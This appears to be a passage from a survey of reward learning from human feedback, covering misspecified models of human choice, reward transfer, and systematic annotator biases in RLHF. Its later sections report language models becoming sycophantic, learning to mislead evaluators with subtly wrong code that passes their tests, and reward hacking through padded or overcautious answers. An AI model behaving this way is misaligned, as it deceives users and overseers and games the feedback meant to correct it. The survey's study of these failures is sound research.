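After people were trained to compare behaviours by partial return, their choices followed the assumed model more closely, but the policies learned from those choices were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the missing zero point described above. Choices that fit a model perfectly may therefore still not contain enough information to recover the reward.

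The smaller experiments need replication. In the training experiment, the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but 1 of 11 from the group trained for regret. In the question experiment, they excluded 33 of 60. Because they excluded people after the training or the new question, the remaining groups may have differed in more than the treatment. The statistical tests also compared hundreds of individual answers, but each person gave about 50, and one person's answers are likely to resemble each other.

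### Informing and steering

Both research groups say they want to improve the data without changing what people value. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibration from manipulation by whether the behaviour shown to annotators is representative. They recommend showing an unfiltered sample of the current policy's behaviour, and warn that a developer could use the same screen to hide failures and get more favourable labels.

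This rule excludes the clearest abuses, but a representative sample can still mislead. Early in training, a car may fall off the cliff road half the time and later learn to drive it safely. Annotators who have watched the early car will choose the inland road, and their choices may prevent the car from learning the shorter cliff road. They need a forecast of how the trained agent will behave, which the developer may not have. Dandekar and colleagues suggest repeating the demonstrations during training so that annotators can update their beliefs as the policy changes.

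Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people turn their values into choices, but not the values themselves. This is plausible in their experiments, because the game fixed the rewards. With real annotators, nobody can observe the underlying values to check that they have stayed the same. The researchers also cite earlier studies in which people who knew an AI system would learn from them overrode their own judgments to teach it a norm, so people may not report what they actually prefer even when the interface is unaltered.

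Asking annotators about immediate outcomes is acceptable if the developer treats the replies as answers to that question, but it becomes steering if the developer presents them as people's overall preferences. In the cliff example, an annotator trained to count only the reward in each clip would have no reason to prefer either road. Their choices would fit the assumed model better, but the developer would no longer learn that the annotator was worried about the cliff.

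## Which wrong assumptions about people change the learned policy

A developer can be wrong about how noisily people choose, what they compare or how far ahead they look. Some of these mistakes don't change the trained policy, but others make it optimize the wrong objective.

### Two standards for an inferred reward

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions about how a person chooses actions matter when an observer infers a reward from that person's behaviour. They assume unlimited data, so the observer knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each state. The observer looks for a reward function that would produce this behaviour under an assumed choice rule. If the person follows a different rule, the observer may infer the wrong reward function.

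An inferred reward can be judged by two standards. The weaker one requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

Suppose a person values three options at 3, 1 and 0, and the observer infers 3, 2 and 0. The first option is best either way, so the inference meets the weaker standard. But the inferred reward ranks two other policies in the wrong order. Tossing a coin between the first and last options is worth 1.5, which is better than always taking the middle option at its true value of 1, but worse at its inferred value of 2. This error matters if something keeps the policy from always taking the best option, such as a limit on how far it may move from a reference policy.

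Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole course of behaviour, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state.
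- Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

### Why a wrong precision keeps the ranking

In a task with several steps, a Boltzmann-rational person takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β · Q*(s, a)). As with comparisons, assuming the wrong precision β rescales the inferred reward but does not change the ranking of policies.

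By the stricter standard, a wrong precision is the only mistake the Boltzmann model can tolerate. Suppose the person follows some other rule, and an observer using the Boltzmann model still always infers a reward that ranks policies correctly. The inferred reward can then differ from the true one only by the three changes above. Shaping and moving reward between outcomes have no effect on Boltzmann choices, and multiplying the reward has the same effect as changing the precision. The person must therefore be following the Boltzmann rule with the true reward, though perhaps with a different precision.

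The precision also has to be the same in every state. Someone who judges code carefully and poetry carelessly does not meet this condition.

The weaker standard is much easier to meet. The Boltzmann model finds the right optimal policies if, in each state, the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones. How often they take the others otherwise makes no difference. Any of the "regular" response rules from quantal response theory meets these conditions.

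The theorem assumes that the person chooses among all the actions at once and that the reward function is flexible enough to reproduce their behaviour. It therefore doesn't apply to the earlier example, in which answer A won a majority against both its rivals but B got the highest reward. The comparisons in that example violated the product rule, so no reward function could reproduce them.

| Assumed choice rule | Mistakes that keep the optimal policies right | Mistakes that keep the whole ranking right |
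|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Any rule that gives every action some chance and makes the best ones most frequent | Wrong precision |
| Maximum causal entropy (reward plus a bonus for random choices at every step) | No simple description | Wrong weight on the bonus |
| Perfect maximization | None | None |

An observer who assumes perfect maximization cannot recover the ranking, even if the assumption is true, because a perfect maximizer's behaviour shows only which actions are best.

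### The same mistake under a KL penalty

Assuming the wrong precision doesn't harm a policy that only maximizes the inferred reward, but under a KL penalty it changes the effective precision.

Suppose annotators have a precision of 1 and split 70/30 between answers A and B, and the reference policy gives each equally often. The table shows what happens if the developer assumes a different precision when fitting the reward.

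| Assumed precision | Fitted reward gap | How often a pure maximizer gives A | How often a penalized policy gives A at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.69 | Always | 84% |
| 1 | 0.85 | Always | 70% |
| 2 | 0.42 | Always | 60% |

Skalse and Abate suggest that the standard of robustness should depend on how the developer will use the reward. With a KL penalty, two rewards lead to the same policy only if they differ by a constant for each prompt. By that standard, the Boltzmann model is not robust even to a wrong precision parameter.

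Small errors do little harm, though. For policies with an entropy bonus, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) bound the loss by a quantity proportional to (true precision / assumed precision − 1)² in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the 70/30 example, the policy loses about 0.0007 of the penalized objective if the true precision is 10% higher than the assumed one. If it is 20% higher, the loss is about 0.0029, or four times as much.

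### Short-sighted people

Getting the discount factor wrong is more serious. Suppose a person can have a reward of 5 now or 8 two steps later, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value to them by 0.7. The later reward is then worth only 3.9 to them now, so they usually take the 5. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.95 would expect them to wait for any reward above 5.5, and so concludes that the later reward is smaller than that. A policy trained on this conclusion also takes the 5, although at a factor of 0.95 the later reward of 8 is worth 7.2 now.

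Skalse and Abate proved that almost no behavioural model is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong assumptions about the effects of actions, even by the weaker standard. The problem comes from potential shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged only at the discount factor used to construct it. Two reward functions can therefore produce the same behaviour in a short-sighted person but have different optimal policies for a patient agent.

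Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, which means steeply for short delays and more gently for long ones. Most inference methods instead assume a constant discount factor.

The theorem requires exact agreement, however, so using a discount factor of 0.949 instead of 0.95 counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate expect such a small error to produce similar policies, but they do not prove this in their 2023 paper.

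### When a small error becomes a large one

In 2022 Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved that a tiny error in a model's predictions of human choices can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also identified conditions under which improving the model is guaranteed to make the inferred reward more accurate.

The logistic rule shows how both can happen. If the model predicts that people choose A 99.9% of the time and they actually choose it 99.99% of the time, the prediction is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the fitted gap is 9.2 instead of 6.9. Around a 70/30 split, an error of a tenth of a point would change the gap by only 0.005.

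The guarantee requires the log-likelihood to be sufficiently curved, so that moving the reward away from its best value makes the observed choices noticeably less probable. For a single pair of answers, this gives

(error in the gap)² ≤ (2/c) · KL(actual choices ‖ predicted choices)

where c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) between the predicted and actual probabilities p. If both lie between 10% and 90%, c is at least 0.09 and the multiplier is at most about 22. As p approaches 100%, c approaches zero and the guarantee disappears.

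A large error in the reward may have no effect on the policy. A maximizer chooses A over B whether the gap between them is the true 6.9 or the fitted 9.2. The error matters when the policy has to weigh that gap against another benefit. If avoiding B's flaw means giving up a benefit worth 8, the true reward favours keeping the benefit, but the fitted reward favours avoiding the flaw.

### Biases that reveal what people want

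Simulations give some idea of how much harm the mistakes identified by the theorems can cause. *Human irrationality* simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including noise, optimism, loss aversion and three forms of short-sightedness. The simulated people acted in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. An observer watched up to 30 steps and calculated the probability of each of 64 possible reward functions.

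When the observer knew the type and strength of the bias, seven of the eight biases, all except the loss-aversion model, could reveal more about the reward than perfect rationality did. This comparison used the most informative strength of each bias. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, revealed less.

A driving simulation shows why a bias can help. A driver wants to merge between two slower cars, and the observer must infer which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead behaves much the same whatever the weight, but one who plans only three or five steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if the weight is high and merges otherwise. The table also gives results from a second inference method, which produces a single estimate of the reward.

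| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward | Similarity of the estimated reward to the true one | Score from optimizing the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

A similarity of 1 means that the two rewards give every feature the same relative weight. A score of 1 is the best possible driving, and 0 is driving straight ahead at constant speed. With four candidates, 25% is no better than guessing. Yet the estimate from the seven-step driver, which was far from the true reward, still led to fairly good driving. The most accurate estimate did not lead to the best driving either. (The second method began its search at the true reward, so its results are probably flattering.)

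All of this assumes that the observer knows the person's bias. When the observer instead assumed that the person was Boltzmann-rational with a precision of 10, inference was much worse, and sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour. If all 64 reward functions are equally likely at first, ignoring the behaviour leaves the true one at a probability of 1 in 64, but a misled observer can become confident in a false one and give the true one a far lower probability.

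One example has a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. A short-sighted person does not see the larger reward in time and chooses the small one. An observer that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one, or more.

An imperfect model of the person's bias often worked much better than assuming Boltzmann choice. This was true when the observer assumed the right bias at the wrong strength, and when it modelled a short planning horizon as steep discounting or the reverse. These comparisons measure the observer's beliefs about the reward, not the performance of a trained policy, and the driving results show that the two can differ considerably.

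### Fitting the precision

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured performance directly. They kept the Boltzmann model but estimated its precision from data. Their simulated people moved around a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where each colour had its own reward. The people first gave feedback for four reward functions the observer already knew, which was enough to fit a precision. The observer then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

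In one test, the people who gave demonstrations were short-sighted and focused too much on the best moment of an experience. Regret is 0 for a policy as good as one trained on the true reward, and 1 for a random policy.

| Observer's model | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann, precision fixed at 1 | 0.37 |
| Boltzmann, fitted precision | 0.11 |
| The true model of both biases | 0.05 |

Fitting a single number, the precision, removed about four-fifths of the avoidable regret, even though no value of it could describe these people exactly. The difference between the last two rows is uncertain because the standard errors are about 0.1. Fitting also helped with each of these biases separately, but not with optimism. Fitting failed in some cases because every candidate reward explained the behaviour about equally well.

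Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating precision does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks an option worth 1 less than the alternative. If the assumed precision is 1, this choice has a probability of 27% under the true reward. If the assumed precision is 10, the probability falls to about one in 22,000, so a single mistake almost rules out the true reward. Underestimating precision makes the observer less certain, but if the person makes no mistakes, the true reward still fits the choices as well as any other.

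This is consistent with the theorem that a wrong precision is harmless to a maximizer, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward that can take any scale. Ghosal and colleagues' observer had five pieces of feedback, and all its candidate rewards had the same overall size, so it could not compensate for a wrong precision by rescaling the reward.

Their advice to err on the low side therefore does not carry over to the usual training of language models, where the scale of the reward is free. Assuming too low a precision makes the observer more cautious in their setting, but it makes the policy less cautious in language model training. It inflates the fitted gaps, as the 70/30 table shows, and the penalized policy departs further from its reference.

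People's precision also affects which kind of feedback to request. Demonstrations were the most informative when people were precise, but comparisons were better when people were noisy, because a noisy demonstrator can do many uninformative things while an annotator has only two options. A study with seven real users deliberately made demonstrating difficult and kept comparing easy. Fitting a separate precision to each type of feedback improved learning from demonstrations, and helped most when the system could choose which type to request. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

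### People who teach

People may also choose their actions to inform the observer. Someone showing a robot how to cross a room might take an exaggerated detour around a rug to make it obvious that the rug is off limits. A literal observer, who assumes that people just act on their preferences, might conclude that the person prefers long routes. Conversely, an observer who expects teaching may see someone who isn't trying to teach pass close to the rug, and wrongly conclude from the lack of a detour that the rug doesn't matter.

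Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan compared these two mistakes in 2019. In their analysis, a teacher chooses the behaviour that works best with a literal observer, and a teaching-aware observer interprets behaviour in the way that works best with such a teacher. If the person and the observer share one measure of success, the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

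1. A teacher with a teaching-aware observer.
2. A teacher with a literal observer.
3. A person who merely acts, with a literal observer.
4. A person who merely acts, with a teaching-aware observer.

Each step in the ranking holds because one side is the best response to the other. The teaching-aware observer is the best response to the teacher, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. The teacher is the best response to the literal observer, so the second pair does at least as well as the third. The literal observer is the best response to someone who acts without trying to teach, so the third pair ranks above the fourth.

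The literal assumption is safer when the developer doesn't know which kind of person is giving feedback. If the person is teaching, the assumption wastes some information but still works at least as well as it does for someone who isn't. This depends on the person teaching well, since a clumsy teacher may be harder to understand than someone who isn't trying to teach.

### Rewards in a new environment

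A reward learned from someone's behaviour is more useful than a copy of that behaviour if it still works when circumstances change. But a person who always crosses a river by the bridge may want to reach the other side or may like the bridge, and these motives could lead to different choices once there is a ferry. Changing only the starting point does not cause a problem, but Skalse and Abate proved that, without restrictions on the possible rewards, none of the standard models of human behaviour can guarantee transfer to an environment where actions have different effects, even if the model is correct.

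Watching people with the same goal in two different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Earlier work gave an exact condition for when it does, assuming the observer knows each person's policy perfectly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) showed that this condition is not enough when the observer has only a finite number of demonstrations.

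The counterexample has two states, and the expert earns 1 for each step in the second. In one environment, the next state is random whatever the expert does. In the other, a single action influences it very slightly. The expert therefore acts almost at random in both, and a reward of −1 for the second state explains this behaviour almost as well as the true reward does. The two environments satisfy the earlier condition because they are not quite the same. But in a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the second state, a policy trained on the reversed reward keeps leaving it. The loss is about 4.8, compared with the 10 that staying there forever would earn.

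Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ, which measures how differently the two environments hide the reward. They consider experts who maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness, such as entropy. If each expert's behaviour is within ε of optimal under the inferred reward, then in any new environment a policy trained on that reward loses at most

ε / (k · sin²(θ/2))

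where k depends on the experts' randomness and other features of the problem. At an angle of 90 degrees, the bound is 2ε/k. At 10 degrees it is about 66 times larger. With only one expert, they can guarantee transfer only to environments similar to the expert's own.

Their bounds with an entropy bonus also worsen exponentially as the experts become more precise. As with the film viewers, some noise helps to reveal how much people value each option. These worst-case guarantees have constants too large to be of much practical use. In a simulated grid, however, transfer did improve as the two experts' environments became more different. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the rewards learned under stronger winds worked better under a south wind.

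In November 2026, Villin and colleagues published a method for choosing the environments in which to request demonstrations. It first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the environment that should reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After the first pass through the environments, the guaranteed loss shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments are available.

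The tests used 100 random mazes with three possible goals. A version of the method without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as rotating through the mazes did with 100 demonstrations. This version often chose mazes that nobody could solve. If the expert cannot reach any goal and wanders at random, the observer learns that all reachable squares are equally good.

Another experiment tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations from a varied set. The worst loss averaged 0.13 with active choice, 0.20 with rotation and 0.24 when all the demonstrations came from one environment. Copying the expert's behaviour from one environment, without inferring a reward, gave 0.20. So inferring a reward was no advantage when the observer had seen the expert in only one environment.

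The simulated experts followed the assumed choice rule exactly, with a known precision. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to experts who depart from it slightly, but with an extra loss that more demonstrations cannot remove. The extension also requires that a single reward function, close to the true one, explain the expert's behaviour in every available environment. This can still hold when the assumed precision is wrong, because that error only rescales the reward. It generally fails for a person who plans three steps ahead, since they may walk past a distant goal in one maze and head straight for the same goal in another where it is nearby.

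## Systematic judging errors in trained language models

If annotators sometimes pick the worse answer at random, the fitted reward gap shrinks but the better answer still gets the higher reward, whereas a systematic error can give the worse answer the higher reward. Comparisons record only which answer the annotator chose, so the fitted reward treats the error as if it reflected the answer's quality. Optimizing the language model against that reward then makes it produce more of whatever misled the annotators.

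### From a slight lean to a habit

Suppose a question has a correct answer and a wrong one that sounds more confident, and annotators prefer the wrong one 55% of the time. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20 in favour of the wrong answer. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and τ = 0.05, the trained policy's odds of giving the wrong answer are exp(0.20/0.05), or about 55 to 1, so it gives the wrong answer 98% of the time.

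When annotators lean towards the wrong answer, collecting more comparisons makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each independent comparison has a 55% chance of favouring the wrong answer, the chance that the majority is wrong rises from 69% with 25 comparisons to over 99.9% with 1,000. If each has a 55% chance of favouring the correct answer instead, the chance that the majority is wrong falls from 31% to less than 0.1%.

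Policies are most sensitive to changes in reward when two answers are nearly tied. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that a tiny change can then make a pure maximizer switch answers. An entropy bonus removes the jump but makes the policy more random. A KL penalty also smooths the change in the example, but it stays steep. As annotators' preference for the wrong answer rises from 49% to 51%, the policy's probability of giving that answer rises from 31% to 69%.

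Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for how much optimization changes any trait of a policy's answers. Let p be the chance that the reference policy's answer has the trait. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/τ) over its answers with the trait, and m₀ the average over the others. Then

change in the trait's probability = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀]

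In the example, p is 0.5, m₁ is 55 and m₀ is 1, which gives the rise of 48 percentage points. The optimized policy gives the wrong answer less often if the reference policy already assigns high probability to the correct one. An error rate of 1% in the reference policy becomes 36% after optimization, while a rate of 0.01% becomes about 0.5%.

When optimization is weak, the formula reduces to comparing the two groups' average rewards. Shapira and his co-authors rely on this simpler test for much of their analysis, but it can give the wrong answer at the values of τ that developers use. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then have a slightly lower average reward than corrections. Very weak optimization would make the policy agree less, but at τ = 0.05 the policy drops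 the fawning answers and agrees more than 99.9% of the time.

### Agreement with users' mistaken views

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, found that annotators in existing human preference data were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and optimizing against the preference models sometimes made answers less truthful.

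Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which the user had added a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

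Next they sampled several answers from a separate model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the chosen one more often sycophantic on prompts where agreement got a higher reward, and less so on the others. A version of the same model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version trained only by imitation. One weakness is that the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions and may have differed in length or tone, so the reward models could have been responding to style.

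Annotators may lean towards agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they did not test this. Working conditions could also matter. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators under time pressure may fall back on superficial features, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points to shifts in the annotator's state as another source of bias.

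### Was the model already sycophantic?

Preference training may not be the source of most sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families at each stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The Perez test measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and ELEPHANT measures how much it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table gives sycophancy scores in per cent.

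| Test | Model | Base | After imitation | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
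| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. Over all nine, the score rose by an average of 0.3 points. Imitation raised the Perez and ELEPHANT scores far more. The largest rise after imitation, from 81.8% to 93.5% for Olmo 3, came in a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

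These results count against preference training as the main source of sycophancy in these models, but they are weaker evidence about the role of human annotators. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the preference data for Olmo 3's Instruct line include pairs judged by GPT models. The line's imitation data include answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which had themselves undergone preference training. A bias from annotators' choices could therefore have entered at the imitation stage, through those models' answers.

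The answer also depends on which behaviour we call sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints on multiple-choice questions. They measured how far a suggestion shifts a model's log-odds separately from how large a lead the model's own answer had, because a small shift can change the answer of a model that was barely sure. Every base model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and gave it more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source.

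Giving way in conversation had a different origin. Base models largely kept their answers when the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, but every post-trained checkpoint, including those trained only by imitation, gave way more often than its base. SycEval's high base scores do not necessarily contradict this, because its rebuttals escalate to arguments and citations.

### Answers that convince evaluators

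Sometimes annotators want the correct answer but cannot recognize it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate a model's answers from before and after preference training, then compared these evaluations with the known truth. After training, the model wrote partially incorrect programs that passed all the tests its evaluators had designed. Its code was less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

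A hypothetical example shows how approval can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two models each get 40% of their programs wrong, but one writes readable code and the other writes tangled code. Evaluators approve every correct program, along with 20% of the wrong ones if the code is readable and 70% if it is tangled. They therefore approve 68% of the first model's programs and 88% of the second's.

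The evidence at the earlier stages is thinner. Sharma and colleagues showed that both people and preference models can favor persuasive wrong answers, but the answers in that study were also sycophantic, agreeing with the user. None of these studies traced a particular persuasive feature from people's choices through a reward model to a policy.

### Length

A longer answer can be better because it contains more, so a preference for length is not always a mistake. *One Bias After Another* (2026) separates length from correctness by using school mathematics, where one can pad a solution without changing whether it is correct. It defines length bias as a reward model preferring an incorrect answer because of verbosity alone.

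Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared people's choices with those of reward models. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Four reward models trained on the same public collection of comparisons scored the wordier version higher in 60% of pairs. Across the five features, exaggeration had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

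In a sample of the training data, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it, and the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured. The reward models scored lists higher in 89.5% of the new pairs, and people preferred lists about as often. For jargon, the reward models' ratings differed from the majority human preference more than half the time.

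Part of this kind of gap would exist even if the reward model matched human preferences perfectly. If people preferred one version of every pair 55% of the time, such a model would score that version higher in every pair, whereas a majority of three annotators would choose it only 57% of the time. The negative correlation with people's choices is harder to explain this way and suggests that the reward models also generalized badly.

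The effect on a trained policy can be large. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), the average answer of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens during standard reinforcement learning against a reward model. A version that rescaled the rewards to discourage padding averaged 1,178 tokens, and its benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the extra length was unnecessary for the improvement.

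Penalizing length can create a different problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty for every token. Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, neither of which happened without the penalty. Longer answers and more confident answers had both scored well, and once length was penalized, the policy relied more on confidence.

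Lamparth and colleagues proved that the standard test of a reward model, which checks its scores on a fixed set of answers, cannot show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward. The tester also has to examine the newly trained policy's outputs. The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias.

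### Familiar wording

Repetitive output may begin with a taste for the familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators reward text partly because it is typical, which they measure by how probable a base model finds it:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the weight on familiarity. Substituting this into the penalized optimum gives

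π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/τ) · exp(r_true(y)/τ)

If two jokes are equally good, the second factor cancels and only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. With α = 0.57 and τ = 0.1, a reference policy that tells one joke 60% of the time and the other 40% would become one that tells the first 94% of the time. Minority answers are usually lost because a real preference is magnified, but here the first joke gains only because it is more familiar.

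The estimate of α comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and finds that the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. However, equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and the more probable ones may simply be clearer.

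The units also don't match, because the fit used log-probability per token while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. If α applies per token and each joke is 20 tokens long, the 60% rises to only 63% at τ = 0.1. The bias in the ratings looks real, but its effect on a policy may be much smaller than this step of the argument suggests.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a language model's own writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favors predictable writing when it acts as a judge. A bias toward familiar text can therefore predate preference training. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), such a bias can remain even in a perfectly estimated reward, and it persists as preference data grow.

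Trained policies do become repetitive, but a preference for stock phrases would not by itself produce the pattern seen in Olmo 3's Think line. Its stories grew more alike in meaning, as described earlier, but Karouzos and colleagues found that the variety of the stories' wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on an index.

Repeated training examples are a simpler explanation for some clichés. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

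Prompting can recover much of the variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, variety in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. This helps users, but it would work whether the repetition came from annotators, imitation or optimization, so it doesn't identify the cause.

### When the judge is an AI model

Replacing annotators with a language model removes fatigue but not bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* summarizes the known biases of AI judges, which favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and text written by themselves or related models. One study it cites found that judges prefer their own writing because they favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it.

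Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three AI judges of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges preferred the flattering version of an answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This undercuts Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that supervision from rules or models could avoid annotators' bias towards agreement. However, the reward models Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattery slightly less often than people did.

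Asking the same AI judge more often does not correct its systematic errors, because every copy makes the same ones. Averaging judgments from 100 people at least cancels out the errors that differ from person to person.

It is less clear how much such habits carry over to trained policies. Of the three model families in Yang and colleagues' study, only Olmo 3 became more sycophantic on all three tests during preference training, and its Instruct line was trained partly on pairs judged by GPT. But the families' training differed in many other ways, so the judge may have played no part in the increase.

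### Too little data or a shared error?

A policy can also exploit errors that no annotator made. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes reward hacking, also called reward overoptimization, in which a policy improves at first and then gets worse while its reward keeps rising. The policy may produce padded or overcautious answers, which look much like the results of biased judging. The two causes need different remedies, and several checks can distinguish them.

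| Check | Too few comparisons | Reward model too simple | Annotators share an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect many more comparisons of the same kind | Error shrinks | Error remains | Error remains |
| Fit several reward models to separate samples | They disagree | They mostly agree | They agree |
| Ask new annotators to judge the trained policy's answers | They disagree with the reward model | They disagree with the reward model | They agree with the reward model |

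The last check is the most informative, provided the new annotators resemble the old ones and work under the same conditions. If reward rises while new annotators like the answers less, the reward model does not represent their judgments. If they like the answers more but an independent check shows no gain in accuracy, the error is in the judgments themselves. Wen and colleagues' programming results fit the second case.

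Limited capacity does not seem to explain why reward models reward sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues found similar rates in reward models with 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, though frontier laboratories may use far larger ones. For reward hacking in general, Miao and colleagues cite studies in which combining several reward models reduced it, as one would expect if estimation error causes part of it.

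Changing the training data tests the cause more directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest drops for vagueness and jargon. For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already chose flattery less often than people did and the correction widened that gap.

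## Training methods that relax the logistic assumption

Adding training pairs can correct a reward model without changing the logistic formula. Other methods change the formula or limit the harm when it is wrong. Nash learning, the matching regularizer and fitted precision are earlier examples. Training annotators instead aims to make their choices fit the formula.

### The annotator who never wavers

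When a share p of annotators prefer A to B, the fitted reward gap is

d = log[p / (1 − p)]

As p approaches 1, the reward gap grows without limit, but the KL penalty stays bounded. A policy that always gives A has a penalty of τ · log[1/π_ref(A)], which is 0.69τ if the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. When every annotator prefers A, the best policy therefore never gives B, however large τ is. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the penalty fails precisely when the data look most certain.

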